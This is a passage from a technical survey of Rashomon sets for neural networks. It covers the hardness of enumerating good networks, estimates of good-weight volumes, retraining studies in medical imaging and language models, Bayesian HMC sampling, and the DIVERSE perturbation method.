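A neural network's output changes continuously with its weights, and so do the usual losses. If a network's loss is below the limit, small enough changes to its weights keep it below the limit. The Rashomon set therefore contains a whole region of weight settings. Such a region is uncountable, so even an infinite list could not include every setting in it.

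Computers store each weight in a fixed number of bits, so the number of possible networks is finite. Li, Barnard and Deng (2024) note in *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* that this number grows exponentially with the number of weights. With 8 bits per weight, a small network of 1,000 weights has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, or about 10²⁴⁰⁸.

TreeFARMS starts from far more trees than it could ever build, so a huge number of candidate networks need not prevent listing the good ones. But networks lack a good way to discard candidates. A final leaf in a tree has a known number of errors, whatever the rest of the tree looks like, whereas every hidden unit in a network can affect every prediction. If one unit adds 6 to the output for some input, another unit with the same incoming weights and the opposite outgoing weight cancels it exactly. Fixing some of the units therefore doesn't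 determine any of the predictions, and the lower bound on the loss stays near zero while enough units remain free.

A search could instead divide each weight's range into intervals and try to rule out whole combinations of intervals. With only two intervals per weight, a network with 1,000 weights has about 10³⁰¹ combinations. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* that the known exact methods for this kind of problem take time at least exponential in the number of variables, which makes them unusable for large networks.

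### Many weights, one function

A list of weight settings would also include the same network many times. Reordering the hidden units does not change their sum, so a network with h different units has h! equivalent versions. That is 3,628,800 versions for ten units and about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ for 100 units.

ReLU units can also be rescaled. For any positive number c, multiplying wⱼ and bⱼ by c multiplies the unit's output by c, and dividing vⱼ by c undoes the change. For example, a unit with incoming weight 2, bias −1 and outgoing weight 3 contributes (2 × 1.5 − 1) × 3 = 6 for an input of 1.5. With c = 10, the three numbers become 20, −10 and 0.3, and the unit still contributes (20 × 1.5 − 10) × 0.3 = 6. Each unit has its own c, so an h-dimensional continuum of weight settings gives the same function. The set of best weights is therefore normally uncountable, even with a tolerance of zero.

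These repetitions make the volume of good weights harder to measure. A program could remove nearly all the repetitions by scaling the incoming weights of every unit to length 1 and sorting the units in a fixed order. But the main obstacle to a list is that uncountably many different functions would remain, because small changes to the weights generally change the function too.

### Counting behaviors instead

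An analyst arguably needs only every distinct behavior, not every weight setting. ArborEnum similarly treats cut-offs as one if they divide the data in the same way. For a network that classifies cases into two groups, the natural equivalent is to treat weight settings as one if they produce the same labels on the training data.

With 100 training cases there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible labelings. If a good model may make at most five mistakes, the number of good labelings is

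C(100,0) + C(100,1) + … + C(100,5) = 79,375,496

where C(100,k) is the number of ways to choose which k cases to get wrong. A large enough network can produce every one of them. Bertschinger and colleagues note that a network with more hidden units than data points can fit any labels exactly, provided that no two identical inputs have different labels.

This list would fit in about one gigabyte, and it has fewer entries than the list of good trees for the restaurant data. But it grows quickly with the number of cases. For 1,000 cases and the same 5% error rate, there are about 10⁸⁵ good labelings.

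Even the short list is of little use, because it treats all cases alike. Each of the 100 cases is mislabeled in 3,926,176 (4.9%) of the labelings, so the labelings don't all agree on any case, and the consensus rule would keep no predictions. All of this follows from the formula, without training a network or looking at any features.

The labelings also omit the differences between networks that the consensus rule is mainly about. Two networks can agree on all 100 training cases but disagree on new ones or rely on different features, just as the house-price models gave the same price with three different explanations. Each labeling in the list covers infinitely many such networks.

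Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, study a set of this kind. They define a model by the labels it gives to N records, so there are 2ᴺ models. They call the good ones the "largest possible Rashomon set" because they don't restrict the type of model. They measure accuracy against the true probability of each outcome instead of the recorded labels, so a person's chance of getting a different prediction depends partly on how uncertain the outcome is. They also show that when the dataset is large and the tolerance is small, the average model in the set is almost as inaccurate as the tolerance allows. Similarly, 95% of the good labelings in the count above contain exactly five mistakes.

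Dai and colleagues caution that some of these models may be difficult or impossible to reach with ordinary training. Their set is an upper limit on the labelings that a real type of network could produce. Working out which labelings a network can produce is a hard problem when it has fewer hidden units than data points.

### The difficulty of training in the worst case

In *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021) asked how hard it is to decide whether a given network has any weights that bring its loss on given data down to a given limit. This is the same as deciding whether the Rashomon set defined by that fixed limit has any members.

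They proved that the problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Problems of this difficulty are called ∃ℝ-complete. They are at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most researchers believe they are harder. The proof turns a system of equations into a training problem. Some of the network's weights stand for the unknowns, and the data points are chosen so that the network can reach zero loss only if those weights satisfy the equations.

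Abrahamsen and colleagues used an architecture designed to be difficult, with some of the connections missing. Bertschinger and colleagues showed that the problem is just as hard for a fully connected network with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer of ReLU units. With one output instead of two, the problem is only NP-complete. They also constructed datasets of whole numbers that the two-output network can fit exactly only if some of its weights are irrational, so a program that tried only fractions would never find an exact fit.

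A hardness result means that, under the usual assumptions, no fast algorithm works on every instance, but the instances that matter in practice may be much easier. Finding the best decision tree is NP-hard too, and TreeFARMS still lists all the good trees for many real datasets. *Can we Agree?* describes computing a Rashomon set as NP-hard and concludes that it requires brute-force sampling, but the tree algorithms are a counterexample.

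The results also concern finding the exact minimum loss. Abrahamsen and colleagues do not know whether it is equally hard to get within a small ε of that minimum, which is all that a Rashomon set with a positive tolerance requires. The difficulty disappears for networks with more hidden units than data points, because they can always fit consistent data. These networks can also produce every good labeling, so the proofs do not show that the networks with the largest Rashomon sets are hard to train.

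In practice, gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, finds good networks with millions of units. But a complete list also requires proof that no other good network exists. Abrahamsen and colleagues note that solvers for NP-complete problems can often prove that no other solution exists, and the bounds in TreeFARMS prove that each discarded branch contains no good tree. Each new run of gradient descent may add another network to the empirical Rashomon set, but no number of runs can prove that the set is complete.

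## Measuring what share of a network's weight space is good

An analyst who cannot list the good networks can still ask what share of the weight space they occupy. This share, the Rashomon ratio, was about 4.5% for the house-price models with both weights between −2 and 2. For a neural network, it is usually far too small to measure by counting, so researchers have instead estimated parts of it or limits on it.

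### Drawing models at random

The simplest method is to draw models at random and count the good ones. A formula from Semenova and colleagues implies that about 18,400 draws are enough to estimate any Rashomon ratio to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. But if the ratio is one in a billion, those draws will almost certainly include no good models, and the estimate will be zero. Coupkova and Boutin (2024), in *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets*, work out how many draws it takes to find at least one good model. A 99% chance requires about 4.6 divided by the ratio, or 4.6 billion draws here.

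Semenova and colleagues used a shortcut for decision trees. They drew trees of depth seven with random questions, gave each leaf the label that best fits the training data, and then corrected the estimated ratio for not having drawn the labels at random. Such a tree can have 128 leaves, and random yes-or-no labels would match the best ones with a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁷%. The largest ratios in their experiments are of the same order, so the ratios are probably small mainly because random labels so rarely match the best ones. The shortcut does not work for networks, because the best value of each weight depends on the other weights.

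For an infinite model class, the ratio also depends on the probability distribution from which models are drawn, and Coupkova and Boutin stress that the choice of distribution is largely arbitrary. For networks, they use the distribution that sets the random initial weights before training.

They also derive a lower bound on the ratio for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Earlier theory had shown that gradient descent in a very wide network reaches a low loss while moving the weights only a short distance. Nearly every random starting point therefore has a good network close by. Each of these good networks sits in a small ball of others that are almost as good, because a small change in the weights changes the loss only slightly. Adding up the probabilities of non-overlapping balls gives the bound.

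Coupkova and Boutin illustrated the formula with measurements of two iris species and a network with four hidden units, and got a bound of around 10⁻¹⁰. This figure is unreliable. With 100 flowers, the proof requires on the order of 100⁷ hidden units or more, and starting weights with a much smaller spread than the example uses. The formula also appears to contain a mistake. The four units have 16 incoming weights, and the volume of a 16-dimensional ball grows with the 16th power of its radius, but the formula uses the eighth power. Correcting that alone would lower the bound to around 10⁻²⁰.

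### Guess and check

Chiang and colleagues (2022) used random draws as a training method, which they called "guess and check". They drew all the weights at random, measured the training loss, and repeated this until a network was good enough. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) reports that the resulting networks did about as well on new data as networks trained by gradient descent, at least on very simple tasks. This supported the "volume hypothesis", which holds that training finds networks that predict well on new data because such networks fill most of the good region.

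A later guess-and-check study by Peleg and Hein found that the guessed networks generalized worse. The study used two classes and at most 32 training examples, and Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, consider larger tasks infeasible. If a random network labeled each example by a coin flip, it would label all 32 correctly about once in 4.3 billion draws. With 300 images in ten classes, the chance would be one in 10³⁰⁰. The odds are better when the correct labels follow a simple rule, because networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions, as *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports. Even so, Pakman and colleagues note that the computation needed rises quickly with the number of examples and classes.

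Wang–Landau sampling, an algorithm from statistical physics, can explore much rarer networks. It changes a few weights at a time and steers away from loss levels it has already visited often. How strongly it must steer away from each level to visit all levels equally often shows how many weight settings that level contains. *Density of states in neural networks* (Mele, Menichetti and colleagues, 2024) applies the algorithm to networks whose weights can take only two values. A network with N such weights has 2ᴺ settings, so counts that cover every loss level also give the Rashomon ratio.

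Pakman and colleagues applied a version of the algorithm to image classifiers with up to 151,862 two-valued weights. They compared only networks with nearly perfect training accuracy, so their counts are relative and do not give a share of the whole space. The longest run took 645 hours.

Among networks that fitted 30 handwritten digits perfectly, the most common kind classified 28.5% of new digits correctly, while networks trained by gradient descent averaged 58.7%. With 600 training digits, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. In these experiments, the networks that training found were unusual members of the Rashomon set, though less so with more data. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, had found more support for the volume hypothesis. For a small network on an artificial spiral dataset, the most common networks with no training errors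 had very high test accuracy.

### The neighborhood of one trained network

Scherlis and Belrose measured something narrower in much larger networks. They took one trained network, the anchor, and estimated the probability that a new random draw from its starting distribution would land near it and behave almost identically. They call this probability the anchor's local volume. For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, the estimate is one in

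10^(3.6 × 10⁸)

which is a 1 followed by 360 million zeros. The number of weights explains much of this. If each weight independently had an even chance of landing close enough, the probability would already be about one in 10^(9.3 million). The estimate for Pythia corresponds to a chance of roughly one in 400 billion per weight.

To decide whether two networks behave alike, Scherlis and Belrose use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one input, let pᵢ be the probability that the anchor gives to output i and qᵢ the probability that the other network gives to it. The divergence is

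KL = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence is zero when the two networks give the same probabilities, and it is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. If the anchor gives each of two words a probability of 50% and the other network gives them 57% and 43%, the divergence is about 0.01 nats. Scherlis and Belrose set 0.01 nats as the limit for the average divergence over all inputs. For Pythia, the inputs were 20 text sequences with 10,926 tokens (words or pieces of words) in total.

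The neighborhood consists of all the networks that one can reach from the anchor in a straight line without the average divergence exceeding the limit. To measure it, a program picks a random direction and searches for the distance r at which the divergence reaches 0.01. In a space of n weights,

volume = Vₙ × average of rⁿ

where Vₙ is the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1. In two dimensions this is π times the average of r².

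The ordinary volume of the good region can be infinite, because some weights may have no effect on the test inputs. In a network for handwritten digits, for example, some pixels were never used in the test images, so the weights attached to them could take any value. Scherlis and Belrose therefore measure the region by its probability under the distribution from which the initial weights are drawn, which keeps the total finite.

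### Why random directions give too small a volume

The formula is exact for an average over all directions, but an average over a few hundred of them is almost certain to be far too small. For example, the house-price ellipse has an area of 0.72, yet r² is 0.1 or less in half of all directions, and averaging over only those would give an area of at most 0.31. The true area is larger because r² is much larger in the few directions near the long axis, which a small sample can miss.

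In high dimensions those directions are too rare to find. Suppose a neighborhood is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 0.01 along the other half. Its volume depends on the geometric mean of the radii, which is 0.1, so the volume is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ times that of the unit ball. A random direction has a component along every axis, so the short axes cause it to meet the boundary at a distance of about 0.014. Raising that distance to the 1,000th power gives a volume estimate of about 10⁻¹⁸⁵⁰ times that of the unit ball. This is 850 orders of magnitude too small, and drawing a thousand more directions would hardly change it. With 31 million weights and the same proportions, the estimate would be too small by about 26 million orders of magnitude.

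Preconditioning reduces the error by favoring directions in which the neighborhood is long, then correcting for the uneven sampling. In the example, one can stretch the long-axis components of each direction by a factor of 10 and shrink the others by the same factor. The stretching and shrinking cancel in the volume calculation. This is equivalent to measuring the ellipsoid in coordinates where it is a ball of radius 0.1, so every direction gives the correct volume.

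Nobody knows the axes for a real network, but Adam, a common training algorithm, already keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient. A weight with large gradients can usually move only a little before the network's behavior changes, so the method uses these averages to sample smaller steps along such weights. This raised the estimates for Pythia by several times the spread of most of the unadjusted estimates.

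A higher estimate is almost certainly a better one because, by Markov's inequality, the probability that an estimate is more than 10ᵐ times too large is at most 10⁻ᵐ. Scherlis and Belrose therefore compare preconditioners by treating the one that gives the largest estimate as the most accurate. They were surprised that, in a network of 4,810 weights, the full matrix of second derivatives hardly improved the estimate, while its diagonal alone improved it a lot. They do not know how far their best estimates still are from the true value.

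### Networks that generalize badly

Scherlis and Belrose expected networks that generalize badly to have smaller neighborhoods. They tested this on image classifiers with 3.4 million weights that sort small photographs into ten classes. They trained one network normally and "poisoned" another by adding a loss term that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images. Both fitted their ordinary training data, but the poisoned one did worse on new images.

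At the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller estimated volume, with or without preconditioning. Its volume had been larger for much of training, but the order switched after around 30,000 steps, when its losses on the validation images and the poison images diverged sharply. Scherlis and Belrose interpret a small volume as a sign of complex behavior, because it takes more information to single out a small region of weights than a large one.

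Both estimates are too low, so some of the gap between them could come from the method fitting one network better than the other. Still, the comparison illustrates a problem with defining the Rashomon set by training loss, since both networks could belong to it. A sample drawn in proportion to volume would probably contain few networks like the poisoned one.

### How fast the volume shrinks

The size of a neighborhood depends on the limit that defines it. Let V(c) be the volume of the region around a minimum in which the loss is at most c above the minimum. For small c,

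V(c) ~ c^λ

so dividing c by 10 divides the volume by about 10^λ. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced as a measure of a network's complexity. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) gives the fuller form, in which a power of −ln c multiplies c^λ.

The area of the house-price ellipse is proportional to the tolerance, so λ is 1 for its two weights. In general, λ is half the number of weights when the loss curves upward in every direction, and it is smaller when some directions are flat. The table shows three losses for two weights a and b between −1 and 1. In the second loss, b has no effect. The third is the loss of a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, when the correct output is always zero and the squared inputs average 1.

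| Loss | Area where loss ≤ 0.01 | Area where loss ≤ 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 1 |
| a² | 0.40 | 0.040 | 1/2 |
| a²b² | 1.32 | 0.22 | 1/2 |

The third area shrinks by a factor of about 6 instead of 10 because of the logarithm. The exponent λ alone does not determine a volume, since a loss of 100a² has the same λ as a² but a region ten times narrower.

For Pythia, the volume grew with the KL limit in a way consistent with an exponent of n/2, about 15.5 million. Raising the limit from 0.01 to 0.1 nats would therefore multiply the volume by about 10^(15.5 million), but the chance of drawing a network within the limit would still be around one in 10^(344 million). Other researchers estimated the exponent from the training loss and found values below n/2. Scherlis and Belrose believe the difference comes from their use of KL divergence, which leaves fewer flat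 directions than the training loss, or from the starting distribution, which limits how much flat directions can add to the volume.

### An infinite set that guessing never finds

The Pythia figure estimates the size of only one neighborhood of networks that behave similarly, and the Rashomon set is larger. The set also contains copies of the same network with its hidden units reordered. Even 10,000 interchangeable units would have only about 10^35,659 orderings, and that exponent is negligible next to 360 million. More importantly, the set contains every equally good language model that makes different predictions, and nobody knows how many neighborhoods these models form or how large they are.

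The figure is a low estimate for one part of the set, so it cannot prove that good language models are rare. The evidence that they are rare is indirect. Guess and check already becomes impractical with a few dozen training examples, and a language model has to fit far more.

A set can be infinite and still have almost no volume. Suppose a model has 100 weights and is good only if each of them lies within a particular tenth of its range. The good region contains infinitely many weight settings, but its share of the space is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A computer testing a billion random models per second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10²⁶ and almost certainly found no good ones. Gradient descent can find such a region because it uses the slope of the loss to choose which way to move each weight.

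### Why volume does not count distinct behaviors

Suppose a network has one hidden unit and computes v · max(0, w·x), where every input x is positive and the weights v and w lie between −1 and 1. Whenever w is negative, the output is zero for every input, so this one behavior fills half of the weight space. The other half contains infinitely many behaviors, one for each slope v·w, and each takes up zero area.

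Larger networks have a similar imbalance. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves that if a small ReLU network can reproduce the data, an exponentially large volume of weight settings in a bigger network computes nearly the same function. With enough data, this volume is far larger than that of the settings that fit the training data but predict badly elsewhere. A huge volume of weight settings can therefore contain little variety in behavior.

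Semenova and colleagues proposed counting predictions instead. Their "pattern Rashomon ratio" is the number of different sets of predictions that good models make on the data, divided by the number that all models in the class make. Networks with different weights that compute the same function are counted only once. But the ratio is not informative for large networks, because it no longer depends on the data. If the networks can produce every labeling of 100 cases, and a good model is one that makes at most five mistakes, the ratio is always about 6 × 10⁻²³.

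Neither ratio can be used to determine whether a consensus statement holds, because a counterexample refutes the statement regardless of the size of the neighborhood it comes from.

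## Retraining the same network many times

The simplest way to look for a good network that contradicts a consensus statement is to retrain the same architecture from a different random seed. Many developers already do this to improve accuracy. A deep ensemble, for example, averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random weights, with the same data in different orders. According to *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024), these networks reliably end up in different basins, which are separate regions of low loss.

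D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data. They compared these models using stress tests, such as measuring accuracy on one group of patients or on images from a different instrument. In image recognition, medical imaging, language and health-record tasks, arbitrary choices such as the random seed changed the stress-test results even though accuracy on held-out data stayed about the same.

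D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this problem from flaws in the data. In one case, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, and a classifier relied heavily on the marks. The marks helped predict the diagnosis in the training data, so other accurate networks would probably learn to use them too. Retraining can expose a weakness only if some of the networks lack it.

### Fifty networks for each medical task

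*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* measures how much the random seed affects predictions for individual patients. The researchers took networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, replaced the last layer with a randomly initialized one, and trained the whole network on medical images. They did this 50 times for each combination of four architectures and five datasets, 1,000 networks in all, and trained 500 more to compare networks of different sizes.

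The 50 runs differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. For EfficientNetB2 trained on breast ultrasound images, the random seed determined about 2,800 of nearly eight million starting weights, yet the 50 networks disagreed on half of the test images. At the other extreme, the ConvNeXt networks disagreed on only 1.2% of blood cell images.

These figures count an image as unstable if even one of the 50 networks dissents. The study also measures how often two randomly chosen networks agree. If n_c of M networks assign an image to class c, the share of pairs that agree is

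Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (M(M − 1))

If one of 50 networks disagrees with the rest about an image, 96% of the pairs of networks still agree on it. Two random EfficientNetB2 networks disagreed on only 10.6% of the ultrasound images. Retraining once would therefore have changed about one diagnosis in ten, even though half of the patients could have received a different diagnosis from some network in the group.

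The networks also differed in overall accuracy, by up to 16 percentage points for one architecture on the ultrasound images. Under the confidence-interval rule, all but two of the 1,000 networks still belonged to their Rashomon sets. McNemar's test, a stricter check, compares two networks using only the images that one gets right and the other gets wrong. For ConvNeXt on abdominal CT scans, it reduced the set from 48 networks to seven. Validation accuracy was a poor guide to test accuracy, so choosing the network with the highest validation score would not have found the best one.

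Theory predicts that two retrained networks disagree about as often as each is wrong, provided the ensemble's probabilities are well calibrated. The table compares the disagreement and error rates for ConvNeXt. The X-ray error is for the best network, so the average error is at least as high.

| Images | Average error | Disagreement between two networks |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 0.8% | 0.4% |
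| Abdominal CT | 4.8% | 3.7% |
| Retinal scans | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| Breast ultrasound | 12.9% | 7.1% |
| Chest X-rays | at least 16.9% | 3.0% |

Disagreement was lower than the error rate on every dataset, and much lower on the X-rays. The retrained networks must therefore share most of their mistakes on the X-rays, and comparing them does not reveal those mistakes. Starting from the same pretrained weights may have made the networks more alike than training from scratch would have.

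### Larger networks and small ensembles

The study found that retraining a larger network produced little or no extra disagreement, even though a larger network can represent more functions. It compared EfficientNetB0, which has 5.3 million weights, with EfficientNetB4, which has 19.5 million. On the retinal and ultrasound images, the larger network was 4.4 percentage points more accurate, and the share of images on which all 50 networks agreed rose by 9.9 and 12.8 points, respectively. On the other three datasets, accuracy and agreement barely changed.

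The averages do not show the changes for individual patients. The ultrasound figures imply that 34 of the 156 test images became stable with the larger network and 14 became unstable.

The study's unanimous ensembles had two, five or ten members. The researchers measured their stability by how often a second ensemble of the same size gave the same answer. For the GC ViT architecture on CT scans, agreement rose from 93.3% between single networks to 95.9% between ensembles of ten. For EfficientNetB2 on ultrasound images, it fell from 89.4% to 87.0%. The ensemble figures are conservative because an abstention by the second ensemble counts as a mismatch, and larger ensembles abstained more often.

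### Which source of randomness matters

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated three sources of randomness: the starting weights, the order of the data, and dropout, which switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting. They trained four groups of 100 networks. In each of the first three groups they varied a different source and held the other two fixed, and in the fourth they varied all three. They repeated this for every combination of five datasets and four batch sizes (the number of examples used for each weight update), training 8,000 networks in total.

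On the three tabular datasets, the starting weights generally caused the most disagreement in predictions and the least similar explanations. Varying all three sources together gave much the same result as varying the starting weights alone. The sources differed less in their effects on the two image datasets. For up to about half of the test images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, at least two of the good networks gave different predictions, although all the networks were about 86% accurate.

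Varying the starting weights often produced fewer good networks than varying dropout, but those networks disagreed more. There were fewer because accuracy varied more across training runs. On ISOLET, a dataset of spoken letters, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.6 percentage points when the starting weights varied and 0.9 when dropout varied. If accuracies follow a bell curve, the best of 100 networks is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. About 26 networks would then be within three points of the best when the starting weights vary, and about 79 when dropout varies. A large empirical Rashomon set can therefore result from consistent training runs rather than from many different solutions.

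In the groups that varied only data order or dropout, all networks started from the same weights. Their stronger agreement may partly depend on those particular weights, since the experiment did not repeat these groups with different starting weights.

Apicella and colleagues compared explanations only when two networks predicted the same class, and measured the share of the most important features that the two explanations had in common. For images, relaxing the tolerance hardly changed this share. Two random selections of a tenth of the features share a tenth of their members on average, however many features there are. The overlap expected by chance is therefore no higher for images, although Apicella and colleagues suggest that it might be, since a tenth of an image's features is a large number (307 for CIFAR-10).

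### Similar predictions, different explanations

*An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2023) shows how much explanations can vary even when predictions hardly do. The researchers trained 100 small networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 larger ones on AG News, a collection of news texts, varying only the starting weights. They kept networks whose accuracy was within 5% of the best, which left 99 for classifying dry beans, 100 for breast cancer, 51 for radar signals and all 20 for news.

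The networks gave almost the same probabilities. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the average distance between two networks' outputs was between 0.002 and 0.032. Müller and colleagues then compared explanations from five attribution methods, using only inputs that both networks labelled the same way. The explanations usually differed widely, both in which features were most important and in whether those features counted for or against the prediction.

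How large the differences seem depends on the measure. On the simpler tabular datasets, gradient-based methods showed small differences in the distance between attributions but large differences in which features ranked highest. The consensus rule also depends on the order of the features, not on the distance between attributions.

KernelSHAP, one of the five methods, estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature subsets, so some of the variation could be random error. Müller and colleagues found that the software's default of 25 samples was too few for many networks and used 300 instead. Across the methods, some networks needed up to twelve times as many samples as others for stable explanations. An analyst who chooses the number of samples by checking one network could therefore mistake noise in another network's explanations for real disagreement.

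Müller and colleagues conclude that anyone who cannot train many networks is very unlikely to discover all the ways of solving a task.

### What retraining costs

Training 50 networks takes 50 times as much computation as training one, and any run that misses the tolerance is wasted. For *Rashomon in the Streets*, researchers trained 116 graph neural networks for 200 epochs (passes over the training data) each. Only 32 came within 5% of the best, so each usable network took an average of 3.6 runs.

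The medical study saved computation by starting from pretrained weights, so its networks needed one to 15 epochs of training. The 1,500 networks processed about 285 million images in total. Apicella and colleagues trained from random weights for 100 epochs, and their 1,600 CIFAR-10 networks alone processed about 7.2 billion images, although the images were much smaller. Other methods avoid most of this computation by altering a network that is already trained.

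Results from a small number of runs are also uncertain. When Apicella and colleagues repeatedly drew ten networks from a group of 100, their estimates of the share of good networks typically had a standard deviation of about ten percentage points. The standard deviation fell to about three points when they made 100 draws.

### The most expensive sample

Retraining finds good networks in whatever proportions the training procedure favors. Bayesian statistics defines a target that does not depend on the procedure. Each setting of the weights w has a posterior probability, which combines how well it fits the data with how plausible it was beforehand:

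p(w | data) ∝ p(data | w) · p(w)

Samples from this distribution are not spread evenly over the Rashomon set. With 40,960 training images, raising the average loss by 0.001 nats divides p(data | w) by about 6 × 10¹⁷. Networks with slightly higher loss can still make up most of the samples if there are enough of them.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, sampled networks from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). HMC treats a network's weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape in which more probable networks lie lower. It repeatedly gives the particle a random push, follows it for many small steps, and accepts or rejects the place it reaches. If it runs for long enough, it visits networks in proportion to their posterior probability.

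For a 20-layer CIFAR-10 classifier, one Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) sample took 70,248 steps, and each step used all 40,960 training images. Each sample took about an hour on 512 of Google's TPUv3 processors. Izmailov and colleagues ran three separate chains, and from each they discarded the first 50 samples and kept the next 240. In total, this took as much computation as more than 60 million epochs of ordinary training. An ordinary ensemble of 50 retrained networks took 25,000 epochs, so HMC took over 2,400 times as much computation.

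The table compares the averaged predictions of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) with those of methods that need less computation. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities, averaged over the test images. The last row shows how closely one HMC chain matched the other two.

| Predictions from | Accuracy | Same top class as HMC | Total variation from HMC |
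|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |
| 50 retrained networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Best cheaper sampling method | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| One HMC chain | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |

By either measure, the ensemble of retrained networks closed roughly two thirds of the gap between a single network and an HMC chain. It matched HMC less closely on corrupted images, such as those with added noise, where it chose the same class as HMC 79.3% of the time, while one HMC chain matched the others 86.0% of the time. The retrained ensemble was more accurate on these images, at 77.0% against 70.9% for HMC, so sampling the posterior more faithfully did not give better predictions on unfamiliar data.

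Unlike TreeFARMS for decision trees, HMC does not provide a complete list to check against. The three chains made similar predictions, but some weights settled in different ranges in different chains. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that the chains could have missed regions containing most of the posterior probability.

### Repeated pretraining of language models

Retraining a language model from scratch means repeating its pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) did this for the five smallest Pythia models, which have between 14 million and 410 million weights. It added nine runs to the existing one at each size, varying both the starting weights and the order of the data. Each of the 50 runs processed about 300 billion tokens.

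Average accuracy was mostly stable across seeds, but models trained from different seeds often gave different answers to the same question. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. At the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If every question has four equally popular options, a κ of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions.

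Two of the ten largest models had sudden spikes in their training loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. Statistics of the weights could reliably predict the final accuracy only after 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Stopping bad runs at that point would save only 16% of their training steps.

van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million weights because of the computing cost. They mention a suite of ten models with seven billion weights each, by Madaan and colleagues, but its checkpoints are not public. A common rule of thumb puts the number of arithmetic operations in pretraining at six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. By this rule, one run of the largest model in *PolyPythias* takes about 7 × 10²⁰ operations. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens would take 3.6 × 10²⁵, or nearly 50,000 times as many. A developer who could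 afford ten such runs would probably rather spend the money on one better model.

### Whether retraining reaches enough of the good networks

The argument for relying on retraining is that different starting weights lead to very different networks. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) found that networks trained from separate random starts made distinctly different predictions, while those sampled around a single training run made similar ones, even when their weights were far apart. None of the popular methods they tested for sampling near one run produced as much variety as retraining. The HMC comparison also suggests that 50 retrained networks approximate the posterior's average prediction reasonably well, with a tiny fraction of the computation.

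Retraining the same network many times may represent the Rashomon set poorly because every run uses the same training procedure. Apicella and colleagues caution that their sets contain only the good networks that this procedure can reach. In the digit experiments of Pakman and colleagues, gradient descent found unusual members of the Rashomon set. Gradient descent also tends to learn simple features, and adding more seeds cannot remove that tendency.

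The HMC comparison can't show whether retraining finds enough of the networks to support consensus statements, because it compares average predictions. Suppose 1% of the networks in the posterior rank age above income and retraining never finds them. Leaving them out changes the average prediction by at most 0.01 in total variation, much less than the 0.074 between HMC chains. The retrained ensemble could match HMC's average predictions almost perfectly and still support the false statement that income always matters more than age.

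Whether retraining samples the right networks depends on which ones the statement is meant to cover. D'Amour and colleagues consider the models that a given training procedure could return. Retraining samples from this group, so it suits a patient who wants to know whether the hospital's own procedure could have produced a different diagnosis. The consensus rule also covers good networks that ordinary training would almost never find, so agreement among retrained networks cannot prove a consensus statement.

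## Altering one trained network instead of retraining

Several methods make many altered copies of one trained network and keep those that stay within the tolerance. Testing a copy takes only a pass over the data. *DIVERSE* (Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues, 2026) adds a search for the alterations that change the network's predictions most. The DIVERSE method produced 640 candidate networks for CIFAR-10 in under nine minutes, while retraining took more than twelve hours.

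### Steering a whole network with a short vector

DIVERSE leaves the trained weights as they are. It changes the weighted sum h that a unit computes, just before the unit's nonlinear step (such as replacing a negative result with zero). The new value is

γh + β

where γ scales the sum and β shifts it. A large network would need thousands of these numbers, too many to search over directly. DIVERSE therefore computes them all from one short vector z, which has between 2 and 64 entries:

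γ = 1 + tanh(z·a) and β = tanh(z·b)

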